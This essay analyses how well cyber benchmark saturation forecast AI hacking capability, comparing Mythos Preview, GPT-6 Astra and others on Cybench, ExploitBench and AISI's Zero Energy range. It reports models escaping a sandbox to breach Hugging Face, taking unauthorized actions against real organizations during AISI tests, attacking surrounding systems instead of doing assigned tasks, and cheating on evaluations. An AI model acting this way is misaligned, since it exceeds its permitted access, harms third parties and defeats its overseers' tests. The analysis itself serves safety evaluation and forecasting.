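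The starting date is also debatable. Axios quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Using that date would add two to four months to every gap. But Armadin's agents had extra training and help from human experts, so they probably reached the top of these tests before ordinary models did.

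Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast for 90% on Cybench was December 2026. If a developer had planned safeguards around that date, nearly everything in the table would have happened before the safeguards were ready.

### How old tests hid Mythos Preview's lead

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and instead gave it, through Project Glasswing, to organizations that would use it to secure their own software. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on Cybench after Anthropic corrected the grading, so those scores could not have justified treating the two models differently.

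Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. On AISI's hardest hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on its expert-level tasks, so that model's two scores differ by more than the 2.8 points between the two models.

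Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview around November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview arrived.

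According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was hard to see partly because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. AISI received a stronger version only after its first round of tests, which probably explains why the two models nearly tied on AISI's hardest tasks, where neither was close to 100%.

The other reason is saturation. Suppose one model is one logit better than another on a 40-task test. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 73%, or nine more tasks. If the weaker model scores 97%, the stronger one scores 98.9%, or less than one more task. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated both Cybench and CyberGym, so these tests could hardly show a lead of any size.

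The lead became visible on newer tests, and much of it comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own test of attacks on digital contracts. Relying on so few tests is probably one reason the interval is wide. Lewis's objection to capability indexes also applies, because a different choice of new tests could have given a lead of four months or ten.

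Results from AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, support the same conclusion. AISI reported in May that the stronger version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

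### Flaws found in practice

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. No unsaturated public benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so there was no trend to extrapolate for that half of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI instead looked at flaws that organizations had publicly recorded. At 21 notable organizations, the number of flaws rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May.

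The timing suggests a sudden gain in ability, but spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and OpenAI had its own program. If an organization spends four times as much on searching and finds 3.6 times as many flaws, its new model may be no better at searching than the old one. Counting flaws per dollar would help separate the two explanations, but the public records don't include spending.

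Reports from individual organizations were mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognizing a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code.

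Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting security flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. Epoch thought the model's main practical benefits in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both save human time, which an organization may notice more than a higher score.

### Models and attackers in real systems

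In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). OpenAI said the models were running ExploitGym at the time.

AISI had a similar failure between July 25 and 28. Models took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards disabled, took the other two in a single run. AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

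Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the models got in by basic means in most of these cases. The incidents show that models can act against real systems without anyone asking them to, but are weak evidence of advanced skill. An older model might have done some of the same things given the same opportunity.

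The timing of such incidents also depends on a model's tendency to leave its assigned task. OpenAI built a simulation in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in AISI's own simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. More capable models could therefore cause more incidents or fewer, so a count of incidents can't replace a measurement of capability.

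In early November the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were finding and fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation by criminals and other hostile groups.

Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying none of the weaknesses involved was new. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

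Attackers who use open models are some months behind the frontier. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Adding that lag to February, when Opus 4.6 passed 90% on Cybench, gives June to September, and the rise in attacks began in September. This is only one match, and the rise also depended on cheap, convenient hacking software, so it could have come at another time. Still, someone forecasting attacks needs to know which models attackers can get, as well as what the best model can do.

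### The Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, the same month that Opus 4.6 passed 90% on Cybench. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was still at High. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out that level. It released the model two days after the rating, with the safeguards that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

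Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, so the score could not settle the rating. On the replacement test, built from 20 flaws made public between June and August, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

According to a footnote, Sol scored low partly because the test limited how many turns it could take, and it reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Using that higher score reduces Astra's gain over Sol from 2.4 logits to 1.6.

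The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorized, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns that some may not permit a complete attack. If 65% of them do, the share Epoch AI assumed for ExploitGym, Astra would have achieved 60% of what was possible. With only 20 flaws, the score also has a standard error of up to 11 points.

The original test, ExploitBench, gives partial credit, while the new version counts only complete attacks. This difference may explain part of Sol's drop from 78.5%. It can't explain Astra's drop, because Astra had a perfect score on the original test and so had already completed every attack.

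OpenAI's strongest evidence for the rating was still the expert-led tests, in which Astra attacked hardened software through previously unknown flaws. Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during the refreshed test. No model can have memorized flaws that nobody knew about, so these results are much better evidence than a score on old flaws.

### Irregular's results by difficulty

The security company Irregular tested the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

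| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Some of this may be chance, but it suggests that the difficulty people predict does not match how hard the challenges are for AI models. If these three groups are not in order of difficulty for AI, forecasters can learn little from progress on them about when models will solve the fourth group, the Elite challenges.

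Results on Irregular's other tests were similarly uneven. On narrower tasks, Astra averaged 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. An attacker must avoid detection when a security team is watching, so an average over all these skills would overstate progress against a defended network.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the successful attacks on hardened software that OpenAI's experts reported. The two assessments used different targets, and OpenAI's experts directed their tests, which may have brought out more of the model's ability. The disagreement matters because both conditions for a Critical rating refer to hardened systems or targets, and OpenAI's framework has no score for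 deciding what counts as hardened.

The size of the improvement from Sol to Astra depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 1.6 |
| SRE-Bench (analyzing software without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
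| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | Infinite |

Allowing for a 65% ceiling raises the ExploitGym gain to 0.8 logits. Even then, a forecast extrapolated from SRE-Bench would show progress more than twice as fast as one extrapolated from ExploitGym. The saturated test can't be used to estimate a rate of progress.

### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route.

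GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

A logit trend can't use these results directly, because the logit is minus infinity for Sol and plus infinity for both Astra models. Suppose Sol also had 12 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76%. The gain between them would then be at least about 2.4 logits, with no upper limit. Adding half a success and half a failure to each result gives a gain of 6.4 logits, but that figure mostly reflects the number of attempts.

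Before AISI tested Astra, a forecaster had only Sol's failures, which give no slope and so couldn't be used to predict a date. After the test, the threshold crossing could be dated quite precisely without fitting a curve, because it fell between the releases of Sol in July and Astra in September.

Counting completed steps could have given some warning. If one failed step ends a 32-step attack like the one in The Last Ones, a model that manages each step 90% of the time completes the attack in only 3% of runs but gets through nearly 9 steps on average. At 99% per step, it completes the attack in 72% of runs and averages 27 steps. The step count shows the weaker model's progress while its success rate is still near zero. Counting steps is harder on Zero Energy, because a network with no planted route has no fixed list of steps.

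Part of the jump may also come from the limits AISI set. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI found in earlier research that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

#### Missing defenders and a setup error

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the result isn't evidence that the models could escape detection or stay inside a defended network. Irregular found no real improvement in evasion between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The range was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

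A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI treats the test as one in which the attacker already has a foothold. The result is better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Despite these limits, AISI concluded that both models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, which is the second of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that AI progress had changed the risk for all organizations.

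Both models now succeed every time, but they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Neither measure is capped at 100%, so a forecaster could keep tracking them after the success rate reaches its maximum. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a drop of more than 60% in both time and cost within about three months would make attacks practical for more people, even if success rates stayed the same.

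### Warning or worn-out test?

On one reading of this history, saturation gives short notice of danger. Within seven months of models passing 90% on Cybench, some had broken into real systems during tests, OpenAI had rated a model Critical, and a model that could solve Zero Energy was on sale. A developer who started preparing as soon as Cybench was saturated would have been right to do so, and would have had a few months to act.

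Almost any test that saturated in early 2026 would have been followed by the same cyber events within the same number of months. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored about 94% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but that doesn't mean science questions predict attacks on company networks. General progress raises many scores together, so a short gap between two events is weak evidence that the first specifically predicts the second. One sequence in one field also can't show how long the gap will usually be.

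Alternatively, saturation may show only that a test is old. Cybench took its challenges from existing competitions, and the same models would have saturated a harder set later. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench but only 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks. Some high scores may not reflect the skill a test was meant to measure, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

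This reading explains more of the evidence, but it would be dangerous to infer from it that a developer can wait for a better test to saturate. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the model had solved 38% of FrontierCyber and 39% of the refreshed ExploitBench. The threshold came well before saturation on those tests, but seven months after saturation on Cybench. Saturation on a hacking test is still a good reason to replace the test and check safeguards immediately, even though it doesn't show when a model reaches the threshold.

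Replacing a test also takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", but models solved it the first time AISI used it.
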